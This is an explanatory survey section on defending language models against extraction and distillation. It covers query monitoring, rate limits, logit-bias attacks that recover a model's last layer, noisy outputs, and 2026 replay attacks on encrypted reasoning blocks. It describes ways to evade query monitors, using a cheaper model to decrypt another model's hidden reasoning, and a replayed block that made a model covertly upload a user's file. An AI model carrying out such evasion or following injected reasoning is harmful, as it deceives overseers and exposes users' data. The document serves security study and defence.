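Most of the "normal" traffic in these tests came from research data sets, each containing only one type of query. Real customers ask about many subjects, and their interests change from week to week. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) re-ran the MMD test on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each scrambled internet address as an account.

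Khilar set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of cases, but the actual rate was 11.6%. When 50 accounts worked together, the test detected a campaign built from mathematics problems 60% of the time and one built from programming tasks 32% of the time. It almost never detected a campaign that used a broad mixture of instructions.

Khilar attributes the difficulty to coordination among honest users, who follow trends, share templates and run scripts from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. Khilar's best detector therefore looks for accounts whose topics differ from the average in the same direction, and ignores how far each differs. Padding an account with ordinary queries makes the difference smaller but leaves its direction much the same. On 17 weeks of conversations held out for a final test, this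 detector caught every campaign of plain mathematics problems, and between 50% and 96% of campaigns in which half the queries were padding. False alarms stayed below 2%.

However, the colluding accounts made up at least 14% of each group tested at these rates. In a real service, 50 colluding accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%, and Khilar found no detector that worked reliably once the share fell to 2.5% or less. The detector also can't determine why accounts share a topic, and a simulated honest team running a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts triggered an alarm every time.

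Evading detection can make the answers a copier collects less useful for training. Khilar trained a small student model on the answers each campaign would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector gave the student at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected campaign did. This result comes from one student and one mathematics test, and a student that already had the skill did no worse when the copier evaded detection.

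### How many alarms would be right

As with Anthropic's classifier, the effect of a 0.3% false positive rate depends on how rare extraction is. Suppose a provider examines 100,000 windows of 1,500 queries each, and in one window in 1,000, 10% of the queries come from an extraction campaign. Assume also that the MMD detector performs as it did for Liu and colleagues, catching 93.7% of such windows and wrongly flagging 0.3% of the rest.

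There are then 100 hostile windows, of which the detector catches about 94. It also flags 0.3% of the 99,900 honest ones, or about 300. Only 94 of the 394 alarms are right, or 24%. In general, if h is the hostile share of windows, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

share of alarms that are right = h·d / (h·d + (1 − h)·f)

| Hostile windows | Detection rate | False positive rate | Alarms per 100,000 windows | Share that are right |
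|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93.7% | 0.3% | about 1,230 | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 93.7% | 0.3% | about 390 | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93.7% | 0.3% | about 310 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 11.6% | about 11,600 | 0.5% |

The last row uses the rates Khilar measured for the MMD test against the mathematics campaign. At those rates, about 199 of every 200 alarms would be false. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates came from weekly traffic rather than windows of 1,500 queries.

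An investigator could reasonably work through alarms when only one in four is correct. Banning customers automatically on the same evidence would be a serious mistake, because three in four alarms are false and, even in a correctly flagged window, 90% of the queries come from honest customers.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only six false alarms in 2,100 test windows, many of which drew on the same pool of honest queries. If the true rate were 0.6%, the share of alarms that are correct in the main example would fall from 24% to about 14%.

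### Karchmer's limit

Better statistics may not be enough to detect extraction. In *Covert Learning* (2021), the cryptographers Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer showed that, for some kinds of function, someone can learn the function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer learns no more than they would from random examples.

Their simplest case is a function that takes a string of bits and reports whether an odd number of certain hidden positions contain a 1. Suppose the hidden positions are the first and fourth of six. A copier wants to know whether the first position matters, which it could find out by sending 100000. That query would look suspicious, so the copier masks it:

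1. It sends two random strings, 110010 and 011101, and gets the answer 1 for each.
2. It adds them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and gets 101111. The function's answers add in the same way, so the copier knows that this string's answer is 1 + 1 = 0 without asking.
3. It flips a bit at random, here the fifth, and gets the mask 101101.
4. It adds the mask to 100000 and sends the result, 001101. The answer is 1. Subtracting the mask's answer, 0, leaves 1, so the first position matters.

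The provider sees only 001101, which looks like another random string. The random flip would have spoiled the result if it had hit the first or fourth position, but this is uncommon when strings are long and flips are few, and the copier can repeat the test with new masks. Without the flip, the provider could use ordinary algebra to discover that the copier had combined earlier queries.

With the flips, telling masked queries from random ones requires solving learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of recovering a secret from many equations when a small proportion of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no efficient program can do this, though nobody has proved it. Canetti and Karchmer extended the masking to decision trees of moderate size, under the stronger assumption that even programs allowed much more time, though less than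 exponential, would fail.

In 2023 Karchmer used this to derive a limit on what he called observational defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence should let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone reverse-engineering it. He proved that if the stronger LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence can do both for models that a moderately sized decision tree can represent.

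The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient detector let through honest customers who send random inputs but stopped every copier, it would provide an efficient way to tell masked queries from random ones, which the assumption rules out. An efficient detector that wrongly flags 1% of these honest customers can therefore catch hardly more than 1% of the masked copiers. The copier needs only one account and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

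### What the limit means for a real service

The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible copier, but it doesn't show that detectors fail against actual copiers, and several of its conditions are far from those of a commercial chatbot. It assumes that honest customers send random strings, whereas a chatbot's customers write sentences, and a provider would notice a flood of random characters. The masking also relies on the answer to the sum of two inputs being the sum of their answers. Combining two requests for Python programs doesn't give a third request whose answer the copier already knows. A masked attack may also need many more queries than a plain one, so a detector that forces copiers to mask their queries can still make copying more expensive.

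A real service also has information that the theorem leaves out. If a copier pays for a hundred accounts with one credit card, masking the queries does not hide the card. In the main example, the detector raised about 94 correct alarms and 300 false ones. Suppose the provider then keeps only the alarms where accounts share payment details, and these make up 80% of the real campaigns but only 1% of the false alarms. About 75 correct alarms and 3 false ones remain, so 96% are correct. This improvement depends on the two signals being independent, but a company that runs its own benchmark from several accounts could trigger both, because it would probably pay for all of them with the same card.

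Linking accounts by payment details can also make query analysis more useful. When Khilar started from 30% of a campaign's accounts, as a provider might after matching payment details, the analysis recovered 96 to 100% of the full set. The conditions were favourable because the campaign's size was known and the thresholds were fitted to the test data.

Campaigns that relay real customers' requests are the hardest to detect, and they need no cryptography. Khilar cites one reported by Anthropic that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, about six per account per day. If relayed traffic follows the same pattern as an honest group's, any test will flag both equally often. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the relay at most 10% of the time.

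Besides monitoring queries, a provider can intervene. Khilar proposes slowing a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that reassigned its slowed requests. In 82 to 98% of runs, it also wrongly flagged honest teams whose software switches to a spare account when one slows down.

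## Rate limits, query costs and less informative answers

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a minute or a day. It applies to every customer, so the provider doesn't have to identify who is trying to copy the model first. How much it protects the model depends on how many answers a copier needs and how much each one reveals. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) measured this in detail for an attack that used only the API to recover the last layer of language models OpenAI was selling at the time.

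### How output scores reveal the size of a layer

Before a language model generates its next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights to score every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. The Llama models of the time had 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

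Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. Its last layer might score "yes" as a, "no" as b, "maybe" as a + b and "never" as a − b. Three prompts could then give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (a, b) | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

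The customer sees the scores but not the hidden states. The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. Every further prompt gives a weighted sum of the first two rows, because two numbers determine all four scores. A customer who notices this knows that the hidden state has two numbers.

To do the same to a real model, the copier collects slightly more lists of scores than the hidden state has numbers, and counts how many are independent. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact mixture of the others, so the copier measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction and looks for a sudden drop. On the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, this method gave 2,047. On GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of the official 768, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model actually uses only 757.

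The lists also contain the weights of the last layer. In the example, rows 1 and 2 are those weights mixed together by two unknown hidden states, and the copier can recover the weights up to that mixing. More queries won't remove the ambiguity, because doubling the hidden states and halving the weights would leave every score the same.

### Five OpenAI models, and what changed afterwards

No commercial API returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers steer the output by adding a bias to the scores of up to 300 tokens. The copier can combine these features to recover the missing scores. It adds 100 to the scores of four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token the model originally ranked first. If one of the four then has a log probability 92 above that token's, its original score was 8 below.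 The copier then repeats this with the next four tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five models.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Cost to find the size | Cost to recover the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
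| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

OpenAI and Google then changed the token bias and log probability features of their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues say only that the changes resemble their own proposals, which included removing the bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that use biases and log probabilities together. Each of these options limits customers, some of whom use the bias to keep answers in a required format.

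Separating the two features makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. A copier who can't see probabilities can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, then calculate the token's score from the bias required. The best version of this method needs 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the API also returns log probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, used rounding errors to recover exact scores from three widely used serving programs that accepted biases and returned only tokens.

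A more specialised rate limit would restrict how many scores a customer can learn for any one prompt. If customers of the four-token model could see only two scores per prompt, they could never find more than two independent directions, whatever the size of the hidden state. But a copier with a second account could ask for the other two scores. To prevent that, the provider would have to pool all customers' query records, which Carlini and colleagues consider a serious privacy risk. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) proposes altering the scores instead, so that counting independent lists no longer gives the correct hidden-state size.

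The attack has always been limited to one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Anyone who wants a working copy still has to train a student model, and most other refinements to the rate limit are meant to make that more expensive.

### Charging in computation

In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make customers solve a puzzle before they can read an answer. The provider sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer must find, by trial and error, an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with a given number of zeros in binary. Ten zeros take about 1,000 attempts on average and eleven take about 2,000, but the provider can check the solution by computing a single hash.

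The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much information a customer has extracted. To measure this, the provider trains up to 250 separate models on its own data and runs each query through all of them. If nearly all of them classify a picture as a 7, the answer reveals little about the training data. If their answers differ, it reveals more, and the query adds more to the customer's running total. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075^x, where x is the gap between this total and what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. A gap of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a gap of 1,000 multiplies it by about 1,760.

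The table gives the total time for each set of queries to two image classifiers, and the accuracy of a student trained on the answers.

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 98.4% |
| Digits: copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
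| Digits: copier with invented images | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 95.2% |
| Digits: copier with real digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |
| Objects: honest customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Objects: copier with photographs of other objects | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Objects: copier with the right kind of photographs | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

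The puzzles made honest customers wait 14% longer for digits and 23% longer for objects. Copiers who had only unsuitable pictures waited hundreds of times longer in some cases. But copiers with suitable pictures trained the best copies and waited no longer than honest customers, because their queries looked the same. The puzzles mainly slow copiers who lack suitable data, and the companies accused of distilling Claude don't seem to have lacked it.

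The penalties are also smaller in money than in time. If a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, 5.9 hours of puzzles cost about 30 cents. And because the difficulty grows exponentially with each customer's gap, a copier can greatly reduce the penalty by splitting the work across accounts. One account with a gap of 1,000 faces a multiplier of about 1,760, but two accounts with gaps of 500 face about 42 each. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing each query's penalty on that query alone, so that opening a new account doesn't lower it, but they left testing this to future work.

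### Giving each account different numbers

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, by Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, directly addresses the problem of multiple accounts. The method protects encoders, models that turn an image into an embedding. Customers use the embeddings to train their own small classifiers, while a copier uses them to train a student encoder.

B4B divides the space of possible embeddings into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and tracks how many each customer has reached. A customer with one task, such as recognising house numbers, stays in a small part of the space: after 50,000 queries, those in the tests had reached less than 30% of the buckets. A copier who wants the whole encoder has to range more widely, and reaches about 80% after 100,000 queries. B4B adds random noise to the embeddings according to the share of buckets reached, E:

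noise = 0.000001 × (e^(13.8 × E / 0.8) − 1)

The noise is negligible at 30%, about 0.0002, but rises to about 1 at 80%, twice the level at which classifiers trained on the embeddings do no better than guessing.

A copier could keep E low by dividing the queries among several accounts, so B4B also changes the embeddings differently for each account, for instance by shuffling the numbers or by rescaling and shifting them. If the true embedding is (2, 5, 1), one account might receive (5, 1, 2) and another (5, 11, 3). This makes almost no difference to an honest customer, whose classifier can learn from either version as long as it stays the same. A copier who wants to combine embeddings from two accounts has to send the same images through both to work out how the two sets of numbers correspond.

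B4B reduced an honest customer's accuracy on a standard set of object photographs from 90.4% to 90.2%. An encoder copied through one account with 100,000 queries reached 12.0% on the same task, compared with 68.1% without the defence. Splitting the queries evenly between two accounts raised the copy's accuracy to 39.6%, while spreading them across six accounts gave 26.6%.

More accounts helped less because matching them used up queries. The copier in the two-account test used 10,000 queries from each account for matching, so ten accounts sharing 100,000 queries would have none left. A copier with thousands of accounts and a larger budget for each would be in a better position, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that case. An honest customer with unusually varied images, such as a search engine, would also receive noisy embeddings.

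The per-account changes work only because the numbers in an embedding have no meaning of their own. A chatbot's customers have to read its answers, so the provider can't shuffle the words. Tracking coverage does carry over to language models, though. CAP, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses coverage to decide how to alter the outputs of models adapted to a task by prompt tuning. As with B4B, honest customers whose requests are unusually varied would probably get worse outputs.

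### Answers that teach less

A classifier's probabilities reveal more than its top answer. If it gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a cat, 25% a dog and 5% a truck, a student model trained on these outputs learns that cats look more like dogs than trucks. The provider could swap the dog and truck figures, which would still give the customer the answer "cat" but would teach the student that cats look more like trucks than dogs.

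*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original model with models trained to be hard to copy. Each replacement learns to agree with the original on ordinary images, while a simulated student tries to copy the replacement from cropped, flipped and recoloured versions. Training rewards the replacement when the student does badly. Students copy a model best when they share its design, so the provider uses three replacements of different designs and gives customers the average of their probabilities.

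MISLEADER cut the student's accuracy on object photographs from 87.4% to 40.7% when the copier received the probabilities. When the copier received only the predicted category, the student's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 71.0%. Accuracy for honest customers rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%. The defense requires the provider to train three more models and run all of them for every query.

A provider can also alter the answers only for suspicious accounts. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the scores and chooses the amount to hit a target accuracy. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally answers 67.1% of a general knowledge test correctly. If a provider set the target at 80% of that, flagged customers would get about 54%. A wrongly flagged customer might prefer this to a ban, or might be worse off because they wouldn't know the answers had become less accurate.

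Random noise averages out, so a copier can repeat a question and take the mean. Averaging 100 answers cuts the variance of the noise to a hundredth. The provider can counter this by tying the noise to the input, so that the same question always gets the same wrong scores and the copier has to find near-duplicates. But a student model learns from many questions at once, which still averages out some of the noise. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how many queries it takes to recover the scores for one input, and say that a similar bound for copying the whole model remains an open problem.

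All of this is less useful when the API returns no scores. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) concludes that no current preventive defence stops attacks on image classifiers that use only the predicted category. A chatbot's text is in much the same position, because the provider can't change it much without giving honest customers a worse answer. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of altering or withholding a language model's output, and most of them barely hurt the student. Removing the written-out reasoning was the exception. It cut the student's score in mathematics from 67.8% to 31.4%, but had no effect on programming, and it would deprive honest customers of the working as well. (*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark that also covers watermarks, compares defences of several kinds.)

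### Hiding the exact parameters

In 2025 Ashley Kurian and Aydin Aysu proposed a defence that leaves the API as it is and changes how the provider trains the model. It targets attacks that calculate a network's parameters from its outputs. These networks have neurons that add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total only if it is positive. A neuron that computes 2x − 6 passes on nothing until x reaches 3, and then the whole network's output starts to change at a different rate. By finding that point and measuring the change in rate, an attacker can work out the neuron's weights, up to a common scale.

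Kurian and Aysu add a term to the training objective that penalises differences between neurons:

error on the task + λ × Σ (distance between the weights of neurons i and j)²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. If neurons are similar, the reasoning goes, they should switch on at almost the same point, and the copier will measure a blend that is hard to separate. According to NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, accuracy changed by less than 1%. Attacks that had recovered unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours failed on the protected ones after days.

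The defence lasted about a year. In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the similar neurons don't switch on together. This never happened in about 1.6 million probes with a suitably small step. The old attack had failed at a later stage, when it sorted its measurements by neuron. It treated two measurements as coming from the same neuron if about ten of their 784 weights were in proportion, even if the rest were not. Under a similar rule, (1, 2, 3, 9) and (2, 4, 6, −5) could count as a match.

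Wu and colleagues instead compared all the weights and each neuron's constant term. On six small networks, recovery of the protected first layer rose from 0% to 100%, with errors of at most one part in five million. They also report that rounding the outputs, a simpler defence, fails against a copier who takes measurements over longer intervals.

Even if the defence had worked, it would not have stopped distillation, because it was designed to leave the model's answers almost unchanged. It also has little relevance to today's chatbots, although the NC State release mentions ChatGPT as an example of a neural network. Carlini and colleagues explain that attacks of this kind don't scale to production language models, which are far larger, take in tokens rather than continuous numbers, and contain components the attacks can't handle.

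### How far a rate limit goes

For a copier with a fixed number of accounts, the time a campaign takes is easy to calculate:

days = answers wanted / (accounts × daily limit per account)

If each account is limited to 100 answers a day, one account would need 27 years to collect a million. With 24,000 accounts, roughly the number used in the campaigns reported in February 2026, it would take about 10 hours. Those campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, too few for a reasonable limit to stop.

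Rate limits work best against a copier who has few accounts and needs many queries. Finding the hidden size of babbage cost only $2 but took up to four million queries. At one query per second, that would take 46 days. The delay gives the provider more time to notice the traffic and link the accounts. It can also make the copy less valuable to a copier who wants current answers, as MiniMax evidently did when it switched quickly to Anthropic's new model.

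Copiers can also need fewer queries if they choose them well. Zhao and colleagues describe how early attacks took millions of queries, while newer ones concentrate on the most informative prompts. In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues have the student attempt each question first and send the teacher the ones it is least sure about. They present this as a response to expensive, rate-limited APIs.

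The number of queries needed for extraction depends on what the student model can already do. In one of Khilar's experiments, a small model gained 9.8 percentage points on a test of school mathematics from just 100 prompts, and 900 prompts gave no further improvement. The model seems to have had the skill already and needed only a few examples to bring it out. A student that lacked the skill gained 7.5 points from 1,000 queries, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, an attacker could collect enough answers for the first student in one day from one account, but collecting 10,000 answers for the second would take 100 days, or one day with 100 accounts.

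## Encrypted reasoning blocks and the replay flaw found in 2026

Rate limits and altered answers protect text that the customer must be able to read. A reasoning trace should be easier to protect, because a provider can withhold it and still deliver a useful answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the readable trace but give the customer a complete encrypted copy. In 2026, researchers recovered the text of these copies on a large scale without breaking the encryption.

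### Why the customer carries the reasoning

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic switched to returning a summary and an encrypted copy with the Claude 4 models.

A model needs its earlier reasoning again mainly when it uses a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, because it has to stop in the middle of a task and wait for the result. Google's *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted block to a "save state" from which the model can resume. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports that including earlier reasoning improved results on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by about 3%.

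The provider could store the reasoning traces, as OpenAI does for customers who allow it, so that the customer's software sends back only a reference number. But some organisations have rules against leaving data with the provider, and storing everyone's traces would cost money and complicate the service. If the customer holds the trace instead, the provider faces the risk that the customer will read or change it.

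The main risk of letting customers read the reasoning blocks is distillation, in which they use the text to train another model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for encrypting the blocks. Letting customers edit the blocks is also dangerous, because models tend to rely on text that looks like their own reasoning. A customer might add a sentence in which the model had already considered a forbidden request and found it acceptable. Authenticated encryption keeps customers from reading the blocks and lets the provider detect any changes.

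### Following a block through a conversation

A turn begins with a user's message and ends with the model's final answer, and it can take several requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about today's weather in Paris:

1. The customer's software sends the question, along with a description of a weather lookup it can run.
2. The model works out that it needs the lookup. The API returns an encrypted reasoning block and a readable instruction to run the lookup for the coordinates of Paris.
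3. The software runs the lookup, which gives 20 °C. It sends back the question, the block, the instruction and the result.
4. The provider decrypts the block and gives the model its earlier reasoning together with the result. The model answers that it is about 20 °C in Paris.

For customers who allow no storage, OpenAI decrypts the block only in memory and discards the reasoning once it has generated the response.

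If the user then asks about tomorrow, a second turn begins, and the software sends the whole conversation again, including the old block. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models ignore it. Among Claude models, Haiku 4.5 drops the old reasoning, while Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep it.

The block is stored in the customer's records as an ordinary string of characters, which anyone with access can copy or publish. Google sets no expiry date on its blocks, so customers can resume old conversations. Customers pay for every reasoning token, readable or not, and the API reports the token count, which researchers later used to check their work.

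### Matthew Green's tests

Green began looking into the blocks in May 2026, after an error message from Claude's API mentioned a signature in a "thinking" block. Despite that wording, the blocks contain no digital signature as far as Green could tell, only encrypted data and values that let the provider detect changes.

*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* reports that the API rejected altered blocks, including ones with parts swapped in from other blocks. But OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unchanged old blocks in the wrong order, in other conversations and even in other accounts. OpenAI's models also accepted one another's blocks, while the Claude models were less consistent.

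Green concluded that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers. But a provider with many keys could also decrypt a block for anyone if the block carried a label identifying its key. Either way, the provider was evidently not checking that the account sending a block was the one that had received it.

A replayed block could be accepted without the model reading it. To test this, Green had a model reason about a social security number, then replayed the block in a new session on a different account. The new session's answer included the same number, although the visible conversation had never mentioned it. He made little further progress, because when he had told the original model to keep something secret, the model that received the block mostly kept it secret too.

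He also found that the length of a block can leak information. He put a secret in an application's instructions and asked the model to do a short calculation if one bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The length of the encrypted block and the model's response time each revealed the bit. Better encryption keys wouldn't prevent this. The method is of little use to a distiller, though, because copying a trace of thousands of words one bit at a time would take far too many requests.

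Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in replays or in the length signal, but said it might add a warning for developers. Green thought this was mostly fair. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, because he thought it better to fix a flaw before anyone finds a use for it.

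Anthropic's answer was defensible at the time because Green had shown that people could move the blocks, but not that they could steal much by doing so. Less than three months later, other researchers published a working attack.

### A weaker model reads the stronger model's reasoning

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested which models could read each other's blocks. Every Gemini model they tried could read the blocks of every other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of the earlier models tested. The Claude models could also read one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read blocks from Fable 5. Providers had a practical reason to allow this, because a customer who moves a conversation to a cheaper model would like to keep the reasoning.

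The cheaper models were worse at keeping the reasoning secret. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for the hidden trace and also filter the output, but they had put less effort into protecting the cheaper ones.

In an example from Panfilov and colleagues, a customer asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. The model tries small primes, finds that the number is 1627 × 5003, and answers 5003. The customer receives the answer and a 36,180-character block containing the model's encrypted reasoning. An attacker attaches that block to a request to the much cheaper Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's servers decrypt it as they would any other block, so Haiku receives the reasoning in plain text, and the attacker gets Haiku to copy it into its visible answer.

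In cryptography, a decryption oracle is a system that will decrypt messages for an attacker. The attacker here never learned the key or had to get past the safeguards on Opus. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 traces through Haiku would cost about $720, or 7 cents each. Someone copying the model would also have to pay for the stronger model to produce the traces, unless they could find them elsewhere.

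Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the value of such traces with a 2026 experiment by Tingwei Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, who used a separate model to guess GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries, then trained a student model on the guesses. The student scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Genuine traces would presumably help more, though the experiment didn't measure that. The result also means that a copier can get some of the benefit even when the reasoning block is perfectly protected.

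### How faithful the recovered text is

The researchers had no original traces to compare with their copies, so they compared lengths. They gave each model 120 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and divided the number of tokens they recovered by the number the API had billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers. Between 82% and 89% of the copies came within 5% of the original length. The copies were about five times as long as the summaries customers can see.

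Matching lengths can't prove that the words match. A copy within 5% of the length of a 4,000-token original could be missing 200 tokens, and a token count won't reveal a wrong number or a reworded sentence. The method also assumes that the API reports its counts accurately. Still, it is hard to see how a weaker model could keep producing text of the right length without reading the block. Panfilov and colleagues describe the weaker models as "fuzzy" decoders and acknowledge that they can't verify every token, since only the providers have the originals.

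Small errors in the recovered text hardly matter for distillation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's student model improved even when trained on reasoning that another model had made up. Accuracy matters much more to anyone using the text as evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### Passwords in published sessions

Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents so that others can study or reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 logged sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They recovered 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys that give software access to a service.

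Only 1,028 blocks (0.3%) contained anything private. But sessions averaged 47 blocks each, so 328 sessions (4.9%) leaked at least one private item.

Some of the personal information was fictional because many sessions came from benchmarks. One benchmark tests whether an agent can book a flight for an invented person with a passport and payment card. The sessions from real users contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. These counts depend on how accurately another language model labelled the data.

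A broader count found 704 private items in the genuine sessions, 64 of which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. This can happen when a developer deletes a password from the readable part of the log before publishing it, but a copy survives in a block. Asking the agent to clean up the log can make the problem worse, because the model lists the secrets it has to remove in its hidden reasoning. The readable text comes out clean, but the new block contains the full list. Because the developer can't inspect the blocks, the only safe course is to remove them all before sharing the log.

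The researchers expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, which seems likely, since nobody has cleaned the private ones for publication. A company that keeps private logs would also be exposed if an intruder copied them.

An attacker could also use replay to insert hidden instructions into a session. Panfilov and colleagues had one OpenAI model reason about always backing up presentations to an outside server, then placed the resulting reasoning block in a conversation with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The user asked only for a script to edit a slide, but the script GPT-5.6 Sol wrote also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server. The visible conversation before the script contained no sign that this would happen.

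### What the encryption didn't check

Neither attack involved working out an encryption key or altering a block. The provider correctly confirmed that its own system had produced the contents, but not that the block belonged to the account, conversation or model now using it. Panfilov and colleagues describe this as authenticating the content of the reasoning but not its context. Associated data can tie a block to its context, but the providers apparently hadn't used it this way.

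The flaw also made extraction harder to detect with the query monitoring described earlier. A provider worried about extraction would probably concentrate on monitoring its strongest model. But a copier could ask that model ordinary questions that never mentioned its reasoning, and send all the suspicious requests to the cheap model. A copier who took blocks from published logs didn't need to query the strong model at all. To notice the theft, the provider would have had to monitor the cheap model too, or check whether the same block appeared in unrelated sessions.

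Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the flaw before publishing their paper in August 2026. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues say the providers mostly fixed the problem by validating blocks more strictly, for instance by tying each one to its conversation and model.

Closing the flaw doesn't undo earlier thefts. After the paper appeared, other researchers reported having used similar techniques. According to Anthropic, people running distillation campaigns commonly edit the earlier part of a conversation, which can lead Claude to print its encrypted reasoning. Some copiers were therefore probably already extracting reasoning from blocks, though neither source gives an amount. Anyone who published a log with its blocks still in place should assume that the secrets in it are exposed and replace them.

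No form of encryption can hide the reasoning from the model that has to continue it. If a user can get that model to repeat the reasoning, the user can read it even when the block is in the account and conversation it belongs to. For this reason, Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden".

### Should users see the reasoning?

Preventing distillation is the commercial reason for hiding reasoning, but there is also a safety reason. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 about cars that are easy to steal, its visible answer advised manufacturers on preventing theft, while the recovered reasoning went over the weaknesses that thieves exploit. If users could read all the reasoning, the provider would have more reason to train the model to keep harmful details out of it. Some researchers fear that such training would teach models to write reasoning that looks acceptable,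 making it less useful for catching misbehaviour. Anthropic gave a related reason in its earlier documentation, saying that it wanted Claude to work through problems with few internal restrictions.

The safety argument doesn't require hiding all of the reasoning, however. Anthropic let users see Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, except for passages that its safety systems flagged, which it encrypted. Encrypting only those passages would do little against distillation, because most of what a copier wants to learn, such as how to solve a mathematics problem, is harmless.

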